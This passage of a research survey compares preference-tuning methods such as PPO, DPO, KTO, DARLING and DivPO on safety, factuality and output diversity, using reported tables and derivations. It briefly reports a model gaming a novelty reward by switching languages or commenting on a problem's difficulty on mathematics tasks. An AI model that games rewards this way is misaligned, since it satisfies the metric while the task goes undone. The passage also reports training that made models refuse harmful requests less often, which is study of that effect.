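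A paper from the student workshop at the EACL conference ranks the algorithms differently. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of ordinary instructions and harmful requests. They then measured how often each model went along with a harmful request, first on new examples from the training source and then on two other datasets, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. Llama-3.1-70B acted as the judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 98% of these decisions. The figures are for a temperature of 1:

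| Harmful requests accepted (%) | Training source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

KTO was about one point safer than PPO on the training source but 32 points less safe on DataAdvisor. A developer who tested only on requests like the training data would have missed the larger gap. DPO seemed to generalize poorly on summaries, but on safety it generalized about as well as PPO, so these results don't support a general difference between online and offline methods.

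Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO but complied with most of the DataAdvisor requests. It can only choose among answers written by the SFT model, which had no safety training and rarely refused. Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 was at least as robust as PPO on summarization, where the SFT model could already do the task reasonably well.

The safety ranking of DPO and KTO reversed when Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2 as the base model and left out PPO. KTO accepted 17% of the BeaverTails requests and 16% of the DataAdvisor ones, while DPO accepted 42% of both. With the previous base model, DPO had accepted only 2.4% of the DataAdvisor requests, so changing the base model made a much larger difference than most changes of algorithm in the table. The paper nevertheless describes its trade-offs as consistent across the two models.

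The methods' settings also differed. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's KL penalty after noticing that the model refused many more harmless requests when it moved too far from the reference model. Beta was 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO. Because each method had one configuration, we can't separate the effect of KTO's loss from the effect of its beta.

### Ordinary instructions outside the training data

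Janiak and colleagues also scored the models on factuality, conciseness, diversity and proactivity, their term for offering a safe alternative when refusing a harmful request. For factuality, the judge decided whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer.

DPO and PPO were nearly equal on new prompts from the training source, where 76.5% of DPO's answers and 77.6% of PPO's met this standard. DPO did better than PPO on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts (66.2% against 58.9%) and on the 533 sequential instructions used by Kirk and colleagues (85.0% against 75.4%). With that many prompts, these two gaps are too large to be sampling error. KTO did slightly better than DPO on all three sets.

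These figures are for a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the paper's tables give two different values for PPO's AlpacaEval factuality, 59% and 66%. DPO scored 63% at that temperature, so the second figure would put PPO slightly ahead. On the training source, DPO's and KTO's answers were at least as concise as the reference only 43% and 40% of the time, compared with 62% for PPO and ORPO. Longer answers are more likely to be complete, so length may explain some of the lead in factuality.

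On Reddit summarization, a task that barely appeared in training, all four algorithms scored about 81%, within one point of one another, on a separate classifier that checked for unsupported claims. Whether the algorithms differ outside the training data therefore depends on which data is used to test them.

DPO's longer answers had one benefit. When refusing harmful requests from DataAdvisor, DPO offered a suitable alternative far more often than PPO, scoring 0.75 to PPO's 0.33. Scoring only whether the models refused would have made them look nearly equal, since DPO accepted 2.4% of the requests and PPO accepted 2.0%.

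The algorithms hardly differed in diversity. On the training source, the average of three diversity measures was between 0.46 and 0.49 for SFT and all four preference methods. On the content measure alone, KTO had the least diverse answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, but it had the most diverse summaries of any preference method in Karouzos and colleagues' experiment with Reddit data. Neither study gives reason to expect a fixed ranking of algorithms by diversity.

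*StatLLaMA* (2026) describes an effort to build a language model for statistics. GRPO brought modest gains in statistics and frequently harmed general abilities, while DPO restored or improved general reasoning without losing the specialist knowledge. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Shenfeld and colleagues' results. But the best DPO model started from a later version of the SFT model than the GRPO models did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

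The other paper, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), studies reward models, which PPO and GRPO depend on. It trained strong models on preference labels from weaker ones, then tested them on other preference datasets without further training. Models that seemed successful on data like their training set could fail on the other datasets, apparently because training had shifted them towards features of the source domain. Online methods generate new answers during training, but the reward model that scores those answers may have learned only what people prefer in one domain, such as Reddit.

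## Can variety change while the win rate stays the same?

The algorithms compared so far differ in many ways at once. A more direct test is to add a preference for varied answers to one algorithm and see whether the win rate changes. In principle it can stay the same, as in the example of Model A with its one story and Model B with its hundred. Several research groups have built methods that test this.

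### Choosing rare good answers over common poor ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps DPO's loss and changes only how the training pairs are chosen. Normally, an experimenter samples many answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best answer with the worst. DivPO instead forms a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, then pairs the most unusual answer in the high group with the most common answer in the low group.

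A threshold $\rho$ sets the size of the groups. If the scores for a prompt run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, the high group contains every answer scoring at least 7, and the low group contains every answer scoring at most 3. Suppose three answers score 10, 9 and 7.5, and the model rarely writes the third. DPO would train the model towards the first answer, and DivPO towards the third. When $\rho$ is zero, the two methods choose the same pairs. The experimenter can measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, how often its words occur in the group, or asking another language model.

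In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, it named more than 10% of these people Astrid. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 10,000 people from each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of correctly formatted answers. The average was 8.5% after online DPO and 54.1% after online DivPO. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is more than sixfold.

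There are no win rates for this task, but DPO and DivPO scored almost the same on two other measures of quality. Over 99% of the answers from both models had the right format, and their average scores from the reward model ArmoRM were 0.139 for DPO and 0.141 for DivPO. The task is easy for DivPO because every correctly formatted answer earned the full reward in training, so varying the answers didn't lower the reward.

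In the second, harder test, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title, and ArmoRM compared its lists with those of the untrained model. The table gives the number of different words in 16 lists for the same title, averaged over 1,000 titles. In this test, DivPO measured rarity by the model's own probabilities.

| Training | Different words | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
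| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7 |

The abstract reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity "while maintaining similar win rates", but the model with that increase, which had $\rho$ at 30%, had a win rate 16 points below DPO's. With 1,000 titles, that gap is far too large to count as a tie. At a win rate equal to DPO's, diversity rose by about 10%, or 12% when DivPO measured rarity by word frequency.

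The increase was also measured on lists of keywords rather than on stories. Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model turn the keywords into one-paragraph stories. With $\rho$ at 30%, the stories from DivPO's keywords had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, and with $\rho$ at 10% they had 4% more. The training pairs were also chosen using ArmoRM, so its scores are not an independent check on quality.

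The difference is easy to see for some titles. Given "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used the word "witness" in 11 of its 16 lists. The DivPO model's most frequent word was "omniscient", which it used five times. Its lists had 58 different words, compared with 31 for the DPO model, and the average reward was the same for both.

### Rewarding answers that differ in meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, built variety into the reward for GRPO. Their method, DARLING, uses a classifier to detect whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning.

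Suppose the model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its share is 2/3, and the other two jokes each have a share of 1. If the reward model gives every joke a 6, ordinary GRPO changes nothing, because no joke is better than the average. DARLING lowers the bug jokes' reward to 4, which is below the new average of 5, so training makes them less likely and the other two more likely.

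Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts and used NoveltyBench to count how many of a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. Ordinary GRPO raised the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.9% to 48.7% but lowered the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08. Training with DARLING raised both, to 55.2% and 5.49.

Some of that rise in quality has nothing to do with variety. DARLING also drops the step in which GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

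| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality only | no | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × variety | yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × variety (DARLING) | no | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

The models in the two middle rows tie on both benchmarks, but one gives about 50% more distinct answers than the other. The models in the second and fourth rows tie on Arena-Hard, where the margins of error are about three points, and the fourth gives more than twice as many distinct answers. The fourth also leads by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, so the two are not quite tied there. These results are better evidence than DivPO's that variety can change while the win rate stays the same, because the scores come from a separate judge, GPT-4o, and the changes in variety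 are large.

Li and colleagues trained each model only once, so an unknown part of the differences is due to chance. DARLING's classifier learned from the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's classifier, so the benchmark measures something close to what the model was trained for.

How variety was measured also mattered. In another version, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a reward for four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. This model scored 53.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 71.9% on Arena-Hard, similar to DARLING, but gave only 3.59 distinct answers. On mathematics problems, it often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

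Qwen3-4B-Base reached 26.9% accuracy on competition mathematics problems when trained with DARLING, compared with 23.4% when trained with GRPO. The gap was larger for the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, which was 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO, as one would expect if DARLING made the attempts more varied.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for unfamiliar text to PPO training. A small network predicts how the model will represent the text once the next token is added, and a larger error gives a larger bonus. The network keeps learning, so the bonus for any one kind of passage fades as that kind becomes familiar. About 80% of tokens get no bonus because they were the model's most likely choice.

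The changes were smaller than DARLING's. On Reddit summaries with Gemma-7B, the average reward was 2.02 with and without the bonus. The bonus lowered the average cosine similarity between two summaries of the same post from 0.76 to 0.75, while the SFT model's average was 0.54. With Gemma-2B, similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.67 and the reward rose slightly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their models are generally still less varied than SFT models.

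They also had GPT-4 pick the more varied of two sets of summaries for each of only 50 posts. GPT-4 picked the curiosity-trained model's set for 46% to 58% of posts, depending on the base model. The main measure of quality was the reward model from training, so these results are not ties in win rate. GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench, which separates models poorly, rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points for all four base models.

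### Counting only the answers that work

If a few changes to the reward can restore variety, ordinary preference tuning may remove only variety that nobody would want. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that varied answers have little practical value unless they are also good. They therefore measure what they call effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among answers that pass a quality test.

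Their main test uses 108 programming tasks. Each task describes an input, such as a list of rows with four numbers each, and leaves the model free to write any function that processes it. The model writes 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a result for every test input. Two valid programs are the same if they return identical results on all of the inputs, however different the code looks. In its simplest form, the measure is

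$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of valid programs that behave differently}}{\text{number of programs written}}$$

Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 12 are valid and 10 of those behave differently from one another. A PPO model also writes 32, of which 28 are valid and 14 of those behave differently. Among valid programs, the SFT model's are more varied, since 83% are distinct compared with 50% of the PPO model's. But effective diversity counts valid, distinct programs as a share of all 32, which gives 31% for the SFT model and 44% for the PPO model. Someone who asks for 32 programs therefore gets more usable variety from the PPO model, even though its valid programs repeat more often.

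To compare models, Shypula and colleagues used a version of the measure based on pairs of programs. As printed, its formula also counts a working program and a broken one as different, which gives a model some credit for failing part of the time. They ran a similar test on 100 creative-writing prompts, where a language model graded the stories' quality and how much they overlapped.

The next table compares models from the same family at different stages of training. The numbers are effect sizes, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the second model in the pair has more varied outputs, and anything above 0.8 counts as large. "RL" covers PPO and GRPO, and an asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.

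| Comparison | Code, effective | Code, wording | Stories, effective | Stories, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, then SFT | 1.36 | 0.21* | 1.66 | 2.53 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.39* | −0.63 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| SFT, then RL | 2.49 | −1.20 | 2.76 | 3.60 |
| DPO, then RL | −0.14* | −0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28* |

Base models have the lowest effective diversity on both tasks because few of their answers are good. SFT models come next, and RL models score clearly higher than SFT models. DPO models score higher than SFT models on stories, but not significantly higher on code. But on code, RL models have the least varied wording, followed by DPO models, then SFT and base models, which are about equal. On stories, preference tuning made the wording more varied, contrary to the usual view that it makes models repetitive.

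These were publicly released models from the Llama and Tülu families, so the data and settings changed along with the algorithm. Some of the RL models had also been trained with DPO first. The table therefore compares stages of training pipelines and can't isolate the effect of an algorithm.

When Shypula and colleagues compared only the valid programs, the ranking reversed, as in the numerical example. Preference-tuned models had more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did. The preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity because they wrote many more valid programs.

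If two models with equal win rates are right equally often, the one that repeats itself more can't make up for it with greater accuracy. In the example, if the SFT and PPO models both wrote 28 valid programs, the one with more duplicates would score lower on either measure. Effective diversity is a good reply to the claim that preference tuning makes models less useful for open-ended work, but it gives no reason to ignore differences in variety between two models of the same quality.

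### The effect of the chat template

Variety can also change without retraining the model. Chat models usually receive a prompt inside a template, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, sent the same requests to the same models with and without this template. When they asked for 1,024 random news items, the templated prompt produced almost only science news, while the bare prompt also produced sports, health and politics news.

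Yun and colleagues tested five chat models on nine tasks, and answers were more varied without the chat template in 41 of the 45 combinations. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct continued short stories from one dataset, the average distance in meaning between two continuations was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it. The researchers suggest that models learn to associate the chat layout with a narrow way of answering.

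The gain in variety came with worse performance. On the AlpacaEval questions, a model trained with the template did consistently better when it was also tested with it. Without the template, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, perhaps because the bare prompt is unfamiliar to such a model.

Yun and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B without a chat template, so that bare prompts matched its training format. This model did better on the AlpacaEval questions than the one with the template, and its output was more varied on most tasks. On creative-writing prompts, its diversity score was 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the model with the template. Its book recommendations, however, were less varied. Quality and variety can therefore improve together in this setting.

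The template's effect is easy to overlook when comparing algorithms. If a base model gets bare prompts and a tuned model gets templated ones, part of the drop in variety will come from the template, but the experimenter may attribute it to the tuning.

### Models that are too varied

A model that stands in for a group of people should be as varied as they are, although more variety has so far seemed better as long as quality holds up. If 90% of a group support a policy, a model that has them support it half the time is wrong, even though its answers are more diverse.

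Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety against such a target. They start from the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which is $C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2$. They then divide the model's value by the target's:

$$R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{target})}$$

If 50%, 30% and 20% of people choose the three answers to a survey question, two random people give the same answer 38% of the time. If a model gives these answers with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, two of its answers match 66.5% of the time, so $R$ is 66.5/38 = 1.75 and the model is not varied enough. If a model picks each answer with equal probability, two of its answers match 33% of the time, so $R$ is 0.88 and the model is too varied, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion.

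Four small chat models were tested on three large opinion surveys, with prompts that described a demographic group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers, and both Gemma models were less varied.

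SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they had started above or below it. On the surveys, all four models were within 10% of the target after roughly 3,000 examples. With less data, fine-tuning could move a ratio further from 1. The model that had started near 1 on the surveys saw its ratio on one of them rise to 2.22 before it fell back towards 1.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can make a model's answers too uniform or too varied. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and small samples lead one fine-tuned model to a 70/30 split and another to 30/70. The errors cancel on average, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two people, so both models are too uniform. Now suppose 90% of people choose the first answer, and a model that started at 50/50 has only reached 70/30. Two of its answers match 58% of the time,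 compared with 82% for two people, so it is too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two values of $C$ is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap is no more than 0.1. A model that has learned the target distribution well enough must therefore be about as varied as the target.

The experiments cover SFT but not preference algorithms. Skobelev and colleagues note that the mechanisms that make preference-tuned models more uniform come from the training objective, so collecting more preference data would not remove them. Their results still mean that a diversity score needs a baseline, because the more varied of two models that tie on win rate may be further from how people would answer.

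### Raising the temperature

It would hardly matter which algorithm had reduced variety if users could restore it at will. The obvious way to try is to raise the sampling temperature. A temperature $T$ raises the probability of each possible next token to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Raising the temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one token makes sense and has a probability of 99.9%, while a thousand unsuitable tokens share the other 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the unsuitable tokens together have a probability of about 9%. An answer with hundreds of tokens gives the model many chances to pick one of them and go off course.

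When Lanchantin and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to get more varied personas, quality dropped sharply. Even at a temperature of 1, fewer than half of the model's answers had the right format. In the keyword task, changing neither the original model's temperature nor the DPO model's beta gave more variety than DivPO at the same average reward.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing DARLING and GRPO at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. DARLING offered a better combination of quality and variety with both an 8B and a 70B model, so raising a GRPO model's temperature does not make it equivalent to a DARLING model. Shypula and colleagues found that effective diversity falls when the temperature is too low, because the programs become repetitive, or too high, because they stop working.

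In Yun and colleagues' experiments, a higher temperature always made answers more varied, but the gain was much smaller with the chat template than without it. Compared with the bare prompt, asking the model to be creative made travel recommendations more varied, hardly changed the stories, and made book recommendations less varied.

A published win rate may not apply at a higher temperature, so anyone who plans to raise the temperature would need to measure the win rate again.

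Other researchers have tried to prevent the loss during training by changing the KL penalty, as in Soft Preference Learning.

### When lost variety matters

Lost variety matters most to people who use many answers together. Writers may want several different drafts, and developers who generate training data don't want a tenth of the people in it to have the same name. Repeated attempts at a hard mathematics problem help only if the attempts differ, and a simulated survey is misleading if the simulated people agree too much.

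Variety can also matter when each person sees only one answer. Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct four times for the first shop to try for a leather wallet, and it answered "Amazon" every time. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. No single shopper would mind the first model's answer, but it would send them all to the same shop. Skobelev and colleagues cite a similar finding by Doshi and Hauser that help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

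For other uses, consistency is better. A question about Einstein's birthday has one right answer, and two patients who ask about the same drug dose should get the same advice. Software that reads a model's output needs a consistent format.

A fixed level of variety will suit only some requests, since the same person may want variety for one and consistency for the next. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that lets the user choose. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, such as "role 3", and earns a bonus if an answer is unlike those of the other roles and passes a quality threshold. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times across the roles, the model named 40 shades, compared with about 18 before training. A user who wants a single ordinary answer leaves the role out.

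## What in the algorithms could produce the differences?

DivPO and DARLING restore variety by rewarding it, but that doesn't explain why ordinary preference tuning removes variety, or why two algorithms with similar win rates might remove different amounts. Part of the explanation is the objective that PPO and DPO share, and part is how far real training ends from that objective's solution.

### How the shared objective exaggerates a majority

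Written out for a single prompt, that objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$ moves the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

The denominators do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a policy $\pi^*$, the exact solution used to derive DPO, and leaves

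$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Now suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is then higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Putting this into the solution gives

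$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy at a beta of 1 writes A 60% of the time, in proportion to people's preferences. At a beta of 0.1, the odds of A over B are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the optimal policy writes A 98% of the time. Even if the reference policy wrote A only 10% of the time, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 would still write A 86% of the time.

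*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) starts from this result. It reports that developers usually set beta between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the majority's odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer A, a model trained with a beta of 0.1 answers B about once in a million times.

The change would barely affect a benchmark score. Suppose the comparison answer is always B, and the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time and is indifferent between two copies of B. A policy that writes A 60% of the time and B otherwise has a win rate of 56%. If it writes A 98% of the time, its win rate is just under 60%. On AlpacaEval 2, those scores would be considered nearly equal.

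Sharpening can be desirable. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of this may have been random error. If 40% of raters chose B over A by mistake, a policy that nearly always writes A is an improvement. The formula is the same if those raters have different tastes, but then the policy rarely writes the response they prefer.

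The proof covers both RLHF and DPO, so it gives no reason for PPO and DPO to differ at the same beta. It predicts that lower betas will mean less variety. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite in their PPO runs, where a higher beta reduced per-input diversity. Raheja and Pochhi also blame mode collapse on KL penalties that are too strong, although their survey restates a theorem that, with no penalty at all, the optimal policy gives only the highest-reward answer. The proof therefore establishes that the optimum sharpens, but not that this sharpening caused the narrowing in any particular model.

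### Separating the two roles of beta

A KL penalty does two things at once. It can be written as the difference between a cross-entropy and an entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the policy produces answers that are improbable under the reference policy. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. Beta multiplies both, so a developer who lowers beta to let the policy move away from the reference also lowers the reward for variety.

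Soft Preference Learning gives each term its own coefficient:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the two-answer case, the optimal policy's probability of giving answer $y$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives the usual objective. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, setting $\alpha$ to 1 restores the 60/40 split at any $\beta$, and setting it to 0.2 makes the policy choose A 88% of the time. Developers can train this policy without reinforcement learning by using a modified DPO loss, which multiplies the policy's log-probabilities by $\alpha$ and the reference's by $\beta$.

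The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ works like a temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, which can change the answers' ranking by probability. For example, if a model starts with X 40% of the time and Y 60% of the time, and X has one possible continuation while Y has two, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, then the most likely answer is Y with its first continuation, at 42%. At a token temperature of 2, that answer falls to 33% and the X answer rises to 45%. Raising the temperature over whole answers brings the three probabilities closer together but keeps their ranking.

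Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with their method on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured quality by Arena-Hard win rate, by reward, and by how probable the answers were under the reference policy, and variety by distance in meaning, logical disagreement and difference in content. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature. In six, it also gave a better trade-off than DPO with sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens.

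Their example stories illustrate the trade-off. When prompted twice for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model named the doctor Amelia both times and gave her a sick father. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of code. With $\alpha/\beta$ at 2, the stories had a Dr. Alanna with her mother and a Dr. Emma Hughes with her sister.

On mathematics, where each model had up to 128 attempts at each problem, variety helped only when the problems were hard. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning was 10% ahead after 128 attempts and matched DPO's final result after only 84. Models with higher $\alpha$ were less likely to be right on a single attempt.

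These experiments show that the entropy coefficient controls variety. They are weaker evidence that the KL penalty caused the original loss of variety, because rewarding entropy would probably make almost any model more varied, whatever had narrowed it. Increasing variety eventually lowered quality. The best results came from values of $\alpha$ between the usual setting and the one that reproduces people's preferences exactly.

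### Where training departs from the optimum

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, but only if the data contain enough comparisons of every answer the model might give. Suppose the data compare A with B and never mention a third answer, C, to which the reference policy gives a probability of 0.1%. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of A and B. A policy with 98% on A, 1.7% on B and 0.1% on C therefore has the same loss as one that puts 98% on C and divides the remaining 2% between A and B in the same proportions.

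PPO would distinguish between these two policies because it penalizes KL divergence from the reference, which is about 0.6 for the first policy and 6.7 for the second. PPO would also sample C, and the reward model would score it. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that, without data covering every answer, a policy can satisfy DPO's training condition and still do arbitrarily badly on the KL-regularized objective. IPO can fail in a similar way. Online RLHF avoids this failure because its KL penalty keeps the policy from producing answers that have zero probability under the reference.

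Training may not find a bad policy even if that policy has a low loss. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that an answer that never appears in the data provides no preference signal, so DPO does not directly raise or lower its probability. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) criticize one earlier proof of failure for assuming that training changes parameters for which it has no samples.

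Rashidinejad and Tian's own proof uses more realistic conditions, with three possible answers, rewards between 0 and 1, and a limited set of policies. If the data compare a poor answer with a good one only once, and the good answer's reward is one point higher, the label has a 27% chance of being wrong under the Bradley-Terry model. When it is wrong, DPO, IPO and SimPO still learn from it as if it were reliable. They construct a case where, at least 10% of the time, the trained policy earns over 0.15 less reward than the best available one. In another case, the model starts as the best available policy and training makes it worse. Both can happen while the model stays close to the reference.

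This proof shows the risk of training on too little data more than it supports online methods. A reward model trained on the same single comparison would presumably make the same mistake and pass it on to PPO.

Raheja and Pochhi describe two hybrids that would help identify the cause. One keeps the offline DPO loss but measures the KL divergence on answers that the model generates during training. The other repeats DPO with new preferences in each round. Spangher and colleagues found that online DPO scored about as well as GRPO, which fits the view that training on newly generated answers matters more than the loss. Bhaskar and colleagues' results fit this view less well, because DPO scored lower than GRPO even when the preference pairs came from the model's own answers.

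The shared optimum also assumes that the labels record how divided people are. If a dataset compares A with B only once, the DPO loss has no minimum at any beta, and the final policy depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. IPO still has a definite optimum. The next table follows from minimizing the two losses for a single pair of answers, with a beta of 0.1 and an even reference policy:

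| Labels that favor A | Optimal share of A, DPO | Optimal share of A, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 95.3% |
| 100% | approaches 100% | 99.3% |

With the same data and beta, IPO's optimal policy is much more varied than DPO's when opinion is divided. This is a reason to expect more varied output from IPO, but a trained network may be far from either optimum, so it doesn't show that developers get more variety in practice.

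### When the preferred answer loses probability

Training can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less probable. Suppose each starts with a log-probability of −100. If training takes the preferred answer to −110 and the rejected one to −130, the loss falls, but the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the paper calls the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

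In the simplest experiment, DPO trained the model on a single prompt, which asked it to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but it went to variants of the same word, such as lowercase "yes".

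A simplified example shows how training can favor the opposite of the preferred answer. Suppose three words lie on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. A language model scores each token by comparing the token's vector with its own hidden state, the internal vector that summarizes the text so far. Training that favors "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the difference between them, which is −1 minus −2, or +1, towards agreement. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

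For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the hidden states, $\mathbf{h}$, that the model produces at each position. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k \mathbf{h}^{+}_{k},\, \sum_{k} \mathbf{h}^{-}_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k \mathbf{h}^{+}_{k}\Big\|^2$$

The plus sign marks the preferred answer and the minus sign the rejected one. A higher score means that the model represents the two more similarly. The derivation treats the hidden states as freely adjustable, which they are not in a real network, so Razin and colleagues also tested it. They trained models on 512-pair groups from UltraFeedback, and the groups had different scores. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into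 the other did not predict the loss.

Their most serious result is that training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse harmful requests less often. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of harmful requests, labeled refusals as preferred, and trained it with DPO. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on unseen requests were similar. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another.

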